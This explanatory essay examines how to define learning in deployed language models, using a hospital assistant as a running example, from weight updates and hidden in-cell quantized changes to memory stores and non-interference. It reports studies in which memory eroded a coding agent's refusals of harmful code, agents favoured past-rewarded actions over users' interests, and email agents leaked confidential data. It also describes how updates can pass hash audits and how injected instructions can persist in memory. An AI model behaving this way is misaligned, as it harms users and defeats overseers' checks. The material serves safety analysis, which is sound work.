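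$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh(\kappa\, P Q^\top).$$

Here $\hat W$ contains the weights from the released file, and $M$ contains the distance from each weight to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small margin. The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, $\kappa$ is a fixed number, and $P$ and $Q$ are thin matrices that training adjusts. Since $\tanh$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its cell, so rounding $W$ with the released scales returns the released codes.

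The cells can hold a surprising amount of information. On published 4-bit releases of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the updated models recalled 83% to 99% of the real facts that Liu and colleagues had written into them. The researchers had first checked that six of the released models did not know the facts, but had not checked the three largest. The updated models could also combine facts from separate sentences. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, they correctly answered 78% to 88% of the obscure questions that the released models had got wrong.

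Keeping the weights within their quantization cells reduced learning little, if at all. In three paired runs on invented facts, models trained with this restriction recalled 58.9% of the facts and models trained without it recalled 59.3%, a difference well within the noise. An unchanged 4-bit file is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing.

Training on the new facts also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Over a cycle of six rounds, accuracy fell 13.7 percentage points, 8.2 of them in the first round. HellaSwag does not measure refusals, so this is only indirect support for the worry about safety training. But it does show that an update can damage an ability nobody meant to change while the rounded weights still match the file.

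Liu and colleagues developed the method because benchmark reports, safety reviews and certificates all refer to the exact bits of a release. Ordinary retraining produces a different file, so the operator has to start the paperwork again. They do not claim that the release's validation or certificate carries over to a model updated with their method, because the updated model computes a different function. But the operator can recover the assessed model exactly by discarding the update, and knows in advance how far each weight can move.

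Knowing how far the weights can move is of limited use for predicting how much the model's outputs will drift. Liu and colleagues used those distances to estimate the drift, then measured it under random changes within the cells. Their estimate was between 16 and 383 times too low. They treat it as a rough guide to how drift grows, not as a certificate.

The match with the released codes also depends on some conditions. The auditor must round with the released scales, because rerunning the quantizer calculates new scales, which can give an unchanged weight a different code. In each of two long sequences of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell. In a larger model, 37,443 weights did so after one update, because the researchers had stored the weights in a 16-bit format too coarse for the smallest cells. With 32-bit storage, none did. Liu and colleagues now check for such weights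 beforehand and hold them fixed.

Repeated updates also use up the space inside the cells. Across four comparable sequences on their smaller model, each update left on average 78% to 85% of the space remaining before it. The operator can make room by quantizing the updated model again, but this produces a new file, with 1.1% to 34.6% of the codes changed. Liu and colleagues say the operator should declare this file a major version. Over five requantizations, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by a total of 0.8 percentage points. Changing 1.2% of the codes lowered accuracy as much as changing 34.6%, so the share of changed codes is a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed.

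In-cell learning also weakens the argument about deletion, because the update is a separate file, of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for the largest models, that the operator can delete as easily as a document. But deleting the file removes everything in the update. If one of a thousand new facts turns out to be harmful, the operator still has no reliable way to remove only that fact.

The table gives the result of three checks on a model that its developer has released as a 4-bit file.

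| What has happened | Hash of the released file | Served weights, rounded to the released codes | Hash of all parameters as served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrained version has replaced the file | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| An adapter runs alongside the file | Matches | Matches, if the auditor leaves the adapter out | Differs |
| The operator has applied an in-cell update | Matches | Matches | Differs |
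| The operator has quantized the updated model again | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| A user has corrected the model in conversation | Matches | Matches | Matches |

Only the last column is a safe version of the weight definition for someone who relies on test results. The other two can show a match for a model that the assessors never tested.

### Whether a context amounts to a change in the weights

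The table's last row shows in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples or corrections in its context while its weights stay fixed. The weight definition does not count this as learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any one query, a model that reads a context gives the same output as a model with slightly different weights that does not read it. An objector can argue that if reading a context and changing the weights are equivalent, it is arbitrary to call only the weight change learning.

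The theorem is about the blocks that make up a language model. Each block has an attention layer, which draws information from the context, and then an ordinary neural network, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the output of the attention layer for a query $x$ alone, and $A(C,x)$ its output when the model also has a context $C$. The difference between them, $\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$, is the effect of the context at that point. As long as $A(x)$ is not zero, adding the following patch to $W$ has the same effect as supplying the context:

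$$\Delta_x W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the patched matrix by $A(x)$ shows why:

$$(W+\Delta_x W)\,A(x) = W A(x) + W\delta\,\frac{A(x)^\top A(x)}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2} = W\big(A(x)+\delta\big) = W A(C,x).$$

The rest of the network gets the same numbers by either route, so it produces the same output. The patch is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Of all the patches that would work for this query, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. Real language models have extra connections that carry a block's input past its layers, so the equivalence requires changing a vector as well as the matrix. Dherin and colleagues checked this version on a ten-layer model trained on simple regression problems, and the outputs of the two routes agreed to about one part in a million.

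A small example makes the theorem concrete. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(C,x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the result is $W A(C,x) = (3,3)$. To get the patch, first take the effect of the context, $\delta = (0,1)$, and multiply it by $W$, which gives $(1,3)$. The length of $A(x)$ is 1, so

$$\Delta_x W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta_x W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

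Without the context, the patched matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(3,3)$, as the theorem requires.

Now keep the patch and ask a second question $x'$, with $A(x')=(0,1)$ and $A(C,x')=(1,1)$. The context should again lead to $(3,3)$, but the patched matrix turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,3)$. That is also what the original $W$ gives, so for this question the patch has done nothing at all. The theorem predicts as much, because the patch leaves unchanged every direction at right angles to $A(x)$. The second question needs a patch of its own,

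$$\Delta_{x'}W=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In this small example, adding the two patches together gives a matrix that works for both questions but fails for a third. Suppose $A(x'')=(1,1)$ and the context makes no difference, so the right result is still $(3,3)$. With both patches, the result is $(6,6)$. A fixed matrix can satisfy only a limited number of independent constraints, and a user can always ask another question. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed update probably cannot represent a context exactly in a general model of this type.

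This largely answers the objection. When a developer trains a model, the new weights apply to every later input. The patch in the theorem applies to one query, and for a language model it would need recalculating for each new word or part of a word. It is also purely a mathematical device. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never computes it, so there is no altered matrix in memory to hash, and nothing remains once the software discards the context. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, so if the equivalence were enough for learning, an untrained network would learn from any input text.

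The objection still holds in a different form, though. The theorem means that even when the weights are fixed, a context can have the same effect as changing them, at least for the current query. When the doctor corrects the assistant's reading of an abbreviation, the next answer is exactly what some altered model would have given. This effect can closely resemble training. In experiments on regression problems, Dherin and colleagues compared these implicit patches with real training on the same examples, and found that both reduced the error in much the same way and changed the weights in similar directions. A supplier who promises fixed weights has therefore said nothing about how far a long conversation can move the answers, and assessors who care about that have to test long conversations.

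An operator can also turn a context into an actual change in the weights, at least approximately. Dherin and colleagues calculated the patches for up to 100 sample queries, then found the single fixed matrix that best approximated them all. In a one-block model trained on regression problems, this matrix worked better on new queries when they used more samples. They see it as a way to avoid processing the same long prompt repeatedly. If an operator installed such a matrix, the served weights would change, and so would their hash.

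### Memories that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, question the division between weights and context more radically. They treat both as forms of memory that compress the data they receive and differ in how often they update. In a standard language model after release, the attention layers respond afresh to every piece of text, which they describe as an infinite update rate. The ordinary network layers, which hold much of the model's lasting knowledge, have an update rate of zero. On this account, even the original training is a kind of in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context.

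"Nested Learning" compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and are aware of the present but cannot form new lasting memories. A language model similarly knows only its training data and its current context. The paper proposes replacing a model's usual network layers with a continuum memory system, made up of several groups of weights that update at different rates. The fast groups adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones retain knowledge for longer. The paper reports promising results for Hope, a model built this way, on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. It also argues that developers should stop dividing a model's life into a training phase and a test phase.

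As a description of current models, the theory is compatible with the weight definition. If one kind of memory never updates and the other always does, the two are far enough apart for the hash test to draw a line between them. The theory mainly shows that this clean line depends on present designs and could disappear if they change.

A model like Hope would have no such gap, because some of its weights change during a single conversation. Hashes taken a few minutes apart could differ, and under a literal reading of the definition, the model would have learned each time they did. The hospital's fifth case, the corrected abbreviation, might then count as learning only because the engineers had chosen to store the correction in fast-changing weights rather than in the context.

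Removing something from such a model could also be harder. Behrouz and colleagues count it as an advantage that when one part of the memory forgets something, the model can partly recover it from another. An operator who wanted to remove a harmful pattern would have to make sure the slower weights did not bring it back.

Comparing the weights only at the start of each session, after the software has done its resets, could repair the definition. Only changes that lasted into the next conversation would then count as learning. But this makes persistence beyond the session the basis of the definition, and a saved note can persist as well as a changed weight can.

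## Learning as a durable write to memory or a retrieval index

If a change counts as learning because it persists, it should not matter whether the change is in weights or text. On this definition, a system has learned if its experience produces a change that survives a reset and that the system later reads. A reset happens at the end of a session, when the software discards the context. Nightly training on users' corrections still counts, because the new weights outlast the session and every answer depends on them. A saved note, a rewritten skill file or a new entry in a retrieval index also counts if it came from the system's experience.

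People who build such products already use "learning" in roughly this way. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* defines continual learning as drawing lasting improvements from a product's own use while making sure they break nothing else. The mechanism can be memory, revised instructions or new weights. The article's author counts more than 20 startups built around the idea. To use this definition, a safety guarantee has to drop the requirement of improvement, as with Mitchell's definition.

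To apply the test, an assessor copies every store and index before a period of use and compares the contents afterwards. The assessor then checks the retrieval logs to see which new entries were loaded into a context. Comparing the contents is more informative than finding a mismatched hash, because most entries are readable text. But a memory in daily use changes constantly, so the assessor will nearly always find differences and must judge which ones matter.

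### How an experience reaches a later answer

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, describe a loop that is common to many memory systems. The hospital's cardiologist, who wants doses in a table without brand names, can serve as an example:

1. Write: the model condenses her request into a short note. The software stores the note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
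2. Retrieve: when she asks a new question a week later, the software computes an embedding of the question and looks for the stored notes whose numbers are most similar.
3. Insert: the software copies the matching notes into the context along with the question. The model then answers much as if she had typed her request again.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that stores its experience as skill files, puts the loop into a formula. If $M_t$ is the content of the store at time $t$, the chance that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

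$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of retrieving item $c$, and $p$ is the model's chance of choosing $a$ once $c$ is in its context. The model $p$ stays the same in every session, but the agent's behaviour can still change because $M_t$ determines which items the sum includes and how likely each one is to be retrieved.

Designs differ in when an agent can write to memory and how stored content is retrieved. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, the agent could save a lesson only after a task had ended, in a separate reflection turn. The software accepted earlier write attempts but saved nothing, which kept confident mistakes out of the store. Each lesson had to be a single rule that paired a situation with an action, and it entered a later context only if the agent chose to search for it. Other systems retrieve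 automatically, before the model generates any text.

Old memories also influence the new ones a model writes. When new messages arrive in mem0, a widely used memory layer, the software shows the model related old memories, and the model writes new memories using both. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a run in which 2,795 conversational turns produced 967 such memories. Most of the text in such a store comes from the model rather than from users.

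### A classifier that learns only by storing

Saving text can count as learning, even if it is only record-keeping. The nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, learns by storing a list of labelled examples, and it gives each new query the label of the closest one.

Suppose the list contains two numbers, 1 (safe) and 9 (unsafe), and the query is 4. The query is 3 away from 1 and 5 away from 9, so the classifier returns "safe". Now someone stores 6 as unsafe. The query is only 2 away from 6, so the classifier returns "unsafe". The dividing line between the labels has moved from 5 to 3.5, and every query between those values has changed from "safe" to "unsafe".

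This classifier learns only by storing examples. It has no trained weights, and its code is the same before and after it stores one, so an auditor who hashed the code would find no change. Under the weight definition, the classifier could never learn anything, although textbooks have long presented it as a learning algorithm.

The classifier also shows how the durability definition can count too much as learning. If someone stores 20 as unsafe, the entry persists and the program compares it with every later query, yet no answer changes, because everything near 20 was already classified as unsafe. Counting the entry is still defensible, because it can affect answers once its neighbours change. If someone later stores 15 as safe, for example, the query 19 returns "unsafe" only because 20 is on the list.

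A language model can reason from a stored note to a question that hardly resembles it, or ignore the note altogether, so nobody can determine the effect of a new entry by measuring how similar it is to a question.

### Agents that improve while their weights stay fixed

The agent in *Memento-Skills* begins with five basic skills, such as searching the web. Each skill is a folder of instructions and code. When the agent fails a task, a language model picks out the skill most responsible and rewrites it. If a skill keeps failing, the agent writes a new one. Each change must pass an automatic test before it takes effect. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, keeps the same weights throughout.

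On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, the agent's success rate on 788 training questions rose from 30.8% in the first round to 54.5% after three more. The second figure overstates the agent's improvement, because it was repeating the same questions and a judge with the correct answers was marking its attempts. On 342 questions it had never seen, which are a better test, it answered 38.7% correctly, compared with 17.9% for a version that retrieved skills and collected feedback but never rewrote or added skills. By then the agent's library had grown to 235 skills.

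Results on GAIA, a set of varied tasks for general assistants, were more modest. The full agent scored 66.0% on the test questions and the restricted version 52.3%, a gap of about nine questions out of 65. Most of the skills the agent had improved in training went unused in the test because no test question was similar enough. A store can therefore grow a lot without affecting most later answers.

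When given corrections, the Mistral Large agent that Tablan and colleagues tested solved 9 of the 97 bank tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. But after solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The version that was told only whether it had succeeded solved fewer tasks but repeated its successes 88% of the time.

Unlike those two experiments, *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows which stored text produced an ability, by deleting the text. Its agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes in memory files. One later goal was to build as many towers as possible with only enough blocks for two. Nearly all of the 13 agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files and ran it again. Its average fell from six towers to two, while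 its scores on three other goals stayed the same. This shows, about as directly as an experiment can, that the agent had the ability because of a few passages in a file.

### When memory makes a system less safe

Stored experience can also weaken a model's safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. The agent then worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked it or changed its weights. The comparison does not show whether the content of the strategies caused the change or whether any added text about completing programming tasks would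 have done the same, but in either case the agent became more likely to help a user who asks for malware.

In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues gave leading models a record of past cases and the ratings each had received. One medical agent's record showed that reassurance had received high ratings. When a user reported having been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across 40 such cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had succeeded in the past over the user's or the company's real interests more than 60% of the time. Without the record, none of the models did so. The researchers wrote the records by hand to elicit this behavior, so the rate does not show how often it happens in practice.

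They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn good ratings. This was one run with ten test queries, but it suggests that retesting a system at long intervals is risky, because a single memory entry can be enough to change its behaviour between tests.

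An agent's failures can increase over time even when memory isn't the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the months before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions, ran the agent on the same 40 probes with each copy in read-only mode, and ran every probe again without memory. They counted a violation only if the agent committed it with memory but not without, and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved entry.

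Violations tended to rise as harmless memories accumulated, even with the probes held fixed. In a simulated medical practice and university office, violation rates reached roughly 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent material. These rates come from probes that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen probes gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

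In one of their examples, an office assistant stores notes about one diabetic patient's treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, a second diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes details from them in its reply, even though every step of the loop worked as designed.

Reviewing each new entry would not catch every such problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. Each agent had a saved note describing a routine that could expose passwords, and the researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless material stored around it. As that material grew to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject any of the added material.

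Memory can do harm even when every stored fact is true. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases designed to expose two faults: bringing irrelevant personal facts into an answer, and agreeing with the user because of stored facts about the user's views. The median model failed 53% of the cases for the first fault and 97% of those for the second.

Telling the model to be careful helps only a little. Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests that feed misleading information into an agent's memory over several rounds, also found that fixed safety prompts were not enough.

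### The case that a store is only a memo

Xu and colleagues accept that agents with memory can improve, but deny that this is learning in the full sense. They write $\theta_t$ for the model's weights and any other lasting settings that determine how it processes its input. For an agent whose only lasting changes are in a store,

$$\theta_t = \theta_0$$

at every later time $t$. If someone takes the store away, the agent is exactly as competent as it was on its first day. Xu and colleagues compare the store to a diary. A person who has written down a lesson can use it only by looking it up, while someone who has absorbed the lesson has it available everywhere.

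They support the distinction with a theorem about how much experience each method needs. Suppose a field has $k$ basic concepts, such as drugs, and the agent must give the right answer for any pair of them. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The agent has stored the correct answers for $n$ of them, and it gets those right. For the other pairs it has to reason from the stored examples, and the theorem assumes that its accuracy there never exceeds some ceiling $\bar\alpha$ below 1. Its overall accuracy is then at most

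$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha.$$

To reach an accuracy of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, it must therefore store at least

$$n_R = \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

examples. With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the ceiling is 50% and the target 90%, the agent needs 80% of the pairs, or 3,960 stored answers. With 200 drugs it needs 15,920, about four times as many.

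A suitable learner that adjusts its weights can do better if the answers follow a rule. The number of examples it needs to reach the target with probability $1-\beta$ is of the order

$$n_P = O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\beta)}{\delta}\right),$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the family of possible rules. The number of drugs does not appear in this formula. If $d$ stays fixed while $k$ grows, the stored-example method falls behind by a factor that grows with $k^2$. But if the answers follow no compact rule, as may well be true of many drug interactions, $d$ is large and much of the advantage disappears.

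Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule from modular arithmetic, in which two numbers $a$ and $b$ combine to give the remainder of $ab + c$ after division by a prime, where $c$ is a secret constant. If the prime is 101, an agent that knows the form of the rule needs only one example, such as 3 and 5 giving 22, to infer that $c$ is 7 and work out the result for every other pair. A system that only looks up stored pairs needs examples of most of them.

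The example also shows how much the theorem depends on the ceiling. A model that can solve for $c$ from one stored example, or that finds the note "$c = 7$" in its store, can answer every pair without any change to its weights. Its $\bar\alpha$ is close to 1, so the theorem gives no lower bound. Xu and colleagues assumed that language models with fixed weights are poor at modular arithmetic, but current models handle such sums easily. They state the condition openly and propose measuring $\bar\alpha$ in each field. They also concede that they have not compared the two methods on a leading model with equal computing budgets, and that existing comparisons favour different methods on different tasks. *Memento-Skills* shows, using unseen exam questions, that stored skills can carry over to new problems, but no version of its agent trained its weights, so the result does not show which method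 needs less experience.

### Whether the distinction matters to someone harmed

The theorem concerns how efficiently a system acquires a skill, but a system may need very little experience to learn something harmful. The customer-service agent went wrong after one generous refund. Dherin and colleagues proved that a retrieved note can have the same effect on a single query as a change in the weights, and a single query can do the damage. If a patient's records turn up in a stranger's email, she has lost her privacy whether or not the weights $\theta_t$ still equal their original values $\theta_0$.

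Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) present *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models. They argue that assessors should judge the whole deployed system rather than the model. An answer can be wrong because the evidence was stale or because the software retrieved the wrong memory, and a benchmark score for the model measures neither problem. They also insist that an operator's estimate of harm include the damage to everyone a failure affects, not only the operator's refunds and fines. On that view, a guarantee to patients that covers only the model's weights leaves out much of what could hurt them.

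Xu and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, because they treat stores as a security problem in their own right. Hostile instructions hidden in a web page normally affect one session, but if the agent saves them, they can affect every later session that retrieves them. If each contact with outside material has a probability $p$ of leaving such an entry behind, the chance of at least one after $n$ contacts is

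$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, the formula gives 63% after a thousand contacts, even though the weights stay at $\theta_0$ throughout. It assumes that contacts are independent and that the operator never detects or deletes anything, so it describes a neglected system.

The distinction does matter for finding and repairing a fault. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring competence by running the system without access to its store, and the same test is a good diagnostic. If the harm disappears, the store was involved, and the operator may be able to fix the problem by editing text. Otherwise, the operator has to check the model or the rest of the software. A repair might prevent harm to other people, though it doesn't help anyone already harmed.

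### Logs that nothing reads

Suppose the hospital's serving software writes every conversation to a log that only auditors can open. The persistent state grows each day, but the assistant has not learned from it because none of it can enter a context. If an engineer later adds the log to the assistant's search, months of conversations can immediately start to affect its answers. An operator who monitors only writes would miss this change because nothing new was written.

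A log that the system cannot read also differs from an entry that it has not yet read. The unused GAIA skills were in the library, and a different test question could have led the system to retrieve them. Because nobody can know in advance that a readable entry will stay unread, it is safer to base a guarantee on whether the system *can* read an entry later than on whether it has done so. An auditor can check whether the system can read an entry by looking at the software's access permissions.

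### Indexes grown by staff and by the assistant

The hospital's library staff add new guidelines to the index, and the serving software adds the assistant's past answers. The assistant can retrieve both after a reset. Only the answers come from its experience, so only adding them counts as learning under this definition. A new guideline can change a dose just as much, but the safety team can ask the person who added it why they chose it.

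The assistant's answers are also likely to have an outsized effect. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) found that retrieval systems tend to rank text written by language models above text written by people, and raised the possibility that human writing gradually drops out of the top results. In the hospital, the assistant's paraphrase of a guideline could displace the guideline itself in the search results. If the paraphrase is wrong, later answers can repeat the error and appear to have a document supporting them.

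An operator can filter the answers a system saves to its retrieval index. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) describes a system that saves an answer only if the source documents support it, its citations are valid, and it adds something new. In tests, the filtered index added 140 documents, compared with 500 for an index without checks. It covered 40.58% of the test material on average, compared with 20.33% for an index that never grew. Filtering reduces the risk of storing an error, but the system still learns from every answer it stores.

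The two kinds of growth are hard to separate when staff react to the assistant. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that users and experts routinely correct deployed retrieval systems' mistakes, while standard tests keep the documents fixed. If a librarian adds a page because the assistant got a dose wrong last week, the assistant's experience has influenced the index through the librarian. The librarian's review still makes this safer than automatic copying, but a log that records only "added by staff" would not show that the assistant's error led to the new page.

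### A note deleted after a week

If the assistant saves a note on Monday and someone deletes it a week later, the assistant had learned something for that week, and any answer it gave during that time may have depended on the note. Deleting the note may not return the system to its earlier state, because the system may have written other things while the note was there.

Deleting the stored 6 makes the nearest-neighbour classifier label the query 4 as safe again. But if the software saved a summary before the deletion, "treat everything above 3.5 as unsafe", and consults it first, it will still label 4 as unsafe.

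Real memory systems routinely write such summaries. In one scenario from *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), an agent stores a message containing a secret code and later writes a summary that repeats it. Deleting the message leaves the code readable in the summary, even in a new session. *Forget the Lineage* describes other copies that remain in backups and in database pages that the software has marked as free but not overwritten. It also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. A backup copy, like the auditors' log, does not harm later answers unless something reads it, whereas the system can load the summary directly into a context.

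Many systems never delete memory entries. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, the usual approach is to lower the ranking of old entries so that they come up less and less often, though the right query can still retrieve them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that forgetting has to mean removing an entry's influence, which requires finding the summaries, rules and plans that the system derived from it.

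Even that may not be enough if the system has acted on the entry. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent draws a faulty rule from its experience, acts on it, and then draws a similar rule from the results, so the error can remain after the original text is gone. Their remedy is to keep only records of what happened and work out new guidance for each task, which gave higher success rates than the other memory designs they tested. An operator who wants certainty can restore a complete copy of the stores from before the entry existed, but this loses everything useful the system has saved since.

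### A session that lasts for months

The durability definition depends on a reset, but a conversation that a doctor keeps open from March to June has none. Read literally, the definition implies that the assistant has learned nothing, even if a correction made in March still affects its answers in June.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a model's stated positions can shift within a single context. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety questions and politics, had them debate or read at length, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. The shifts were mostly smaller when the models did their own research, and GPT-5's was only 1.7%. On a hospital ward,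 a model would typically read long documents pasted in by a doctor, not debate someone trying to change its position.

In tests of one-sided persuasion, the models' stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, but their choices of action kept changing as the conversation got longer. Testing only short conversations would have missed part of the effect.

One repair is to replace the reset with a limit. Anything that can still affect answers beyond the limit counts as learning, whether it is in a store or in the context. The limit could reasonably be the longest session the assessors tested, since their evidence covers the effects of a growing context up to that point. It should cover text as well as time, because a conversation can take in a whole book in an afternoon or sit idle for a month without its context changing. The supplier can enforce the limit by closing sessions that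 reach it.

### Who writes, what gets read and how long it lasts

These cases lead to a more precise definition. A change counts as learning if the system's experience caused it, the system can read the result later, and the result lasts longer than the stated time limit. The table applies these conditions to the six hospital cases and three of the harder ones, with a limit of one day.

| Case | Who or what writes | Can the assistant read it later? | How long it lasts | Learning? |
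|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly training on corrections | Supplier's software, from staff corrections | Yes | Until someone restores older weights | Yes |
| Saved note of a preference | The assistant | Yes | Until someone deletes it and its copies | Yes |
| New guidelines | Library staff | Yes | Until staff remove them | No, unless staff are responding to the assistant's answers |
| Own answers in the index | Serving software | Yes | Until someone removes them | Yes |
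| Correction in a one-hour conversation | The doctor, in the context only | Only in that session | An hour | No |
| New date | The serving software, from the clock | Only the current date | Until the next date | No |
| Log that only auditors can open | Serving software | No | Until the log expires | No |
| Note deleted after a week, with no copies | The assistant | Yes, for a week | A week | Yes, for that week |
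| Correction in a conversation open for months | The doctor, in the context only | Yes, in the same session | Months | Yes |

The hospital can ask the supplier for controls that correspond to each condition. The supplier can label every entry with the person or program that wrote it and the session it came from, and list which stores the serving software can search. It can also set an expiry date for each kind of entry and show that deleting an entry also removes its content from the summaries. Abbas and colleagues call for much the same controls, arguing that operators should govern an assistant's memory like any other sensitive database, with rules for writing, access, expiry and deletion.

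## Learning as dependence of future behaviour on past experience

Comparing weights or stores works only if someone has listed every place the system can store information, and it is easy to leave one out. Suppose the hospital's search software counts how often doctors open each guideline and ranks the popular ones higher. The counts are not among the model's weights, and few people would think of them as the assistant's memory, but they affect which guideline the assistant reads before it answers. Under the broadest definition of learning, a system has learned if its past experience affects how it behaves now, regardless of where it stores information.

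To state this exactly, let $h$ be a history, meaning all the inputs, outputs and feedback since the assessment. Let $x$ be a probe, $d$ the date, and $c$ the rest of the context that the tester supplies, such as the operator's instructions. Experience makes no difference if

$$P(y \mid h, x, d, c) = P(y \mid h', x, d, c)$$

for every pair of histories $h$ and $h'$, every probe $x$ and every output $y$. Strictly, a system that meets this condition is one that cannot learn. To find out whether a particular system has learned so far, a tester compares its actual history with an empty one.

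The fixed context $c$ covers only what the tester supplies, and the software can still add whatever it retrieves. If the tester also fixed the saved notes that the software copies in, a model with fixed weights would always pass, because the same weights and the same text give the same distribution of answers. The test holds the date $d$ fixed so that its effect isn't confused with the effect of experience. Measuring the date's own effect requires a separate test that varies $d$ and holds the history fixed.

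### Non-interference

Computer scientists worked out a condition of this form for keeping military secrets. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted an exact way to say that what cleared staff do on a shared computer must have no effect on what uncleared staff can see. Their test takes any sequence of commands, deletes the ones that cleared staff gave, and runs the rest. If uncleared staff see the same output either way, whatever the sequence, the cleared staff do not interfere with them:

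$$\text{output}(\alpha) = \text{output}(\text{purge}(\alpha)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the full sequence and $\text{purge}(\alpha)$ is what remains after the deletion. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the last command in a sequence as an experiment that a user performs to learn about the earlier ones, and a probe serves the same purpose.

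Goguen and Meseguer compare a history with a purged copy of it, in which some events have been deleted, whereas the learning definition compares any two histories. The two comparisons are equivalent if the purge deletes everything before the probe, because if every history gives the same output as an empty one, all histories give the same output.

The older definition is more flexible because it specifies whose actions must not affect the system's behaviour. The hospital wants library staff to be able to change the assistant's answers by adding guidelines, but it does not want one doctor's conversations to change the answers another doctor receives. Under this definition, the hospital can state both requirements without deciding whether an edit to the index counts as the assistant's experience.

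Rushby's report also covers influence that is allowed to pass only through a named intermediary. For example, secret material may be allowed to reach a less secret level only after an official has downgraded it. In the hospital, a doctor's correction might be allowed to affect colleagues only once a librarian has approved it. Rushby notes that Goguen and Meseguer's first definition of this was wrong. A correct definition has to consider everything that happens after the correction, because the correction is allowed to affect others only if the librarian later acts on it.

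Exact non-interference is too strict for systems that involve chance. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give the example of a computer that scrambles a message by combining it with a random string. Someone who sees only the result cannot recover the message, but the system still fails this standard because deleting the message changes the exact characters on the screen. If the string is perfectly random, though, the characters have the same probabilities with or without the message. Language models also choose their words partly by chance, so the learning definition compares distributions of answers.

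### Proving that the past makes no difference

Nobody can run through every history, but for some systems an engineer can prove the condition one step at a time. The method is called an unwinding theorem, and Rushby gives a version with a full proof. Take the log that only the hospital's auditors can open. The engineer declares that two states of the system look alike if they differ only in the log, and then checks that:

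- states that look alike give the same answers to the same question;
- states that look alike still do so after the same operation;
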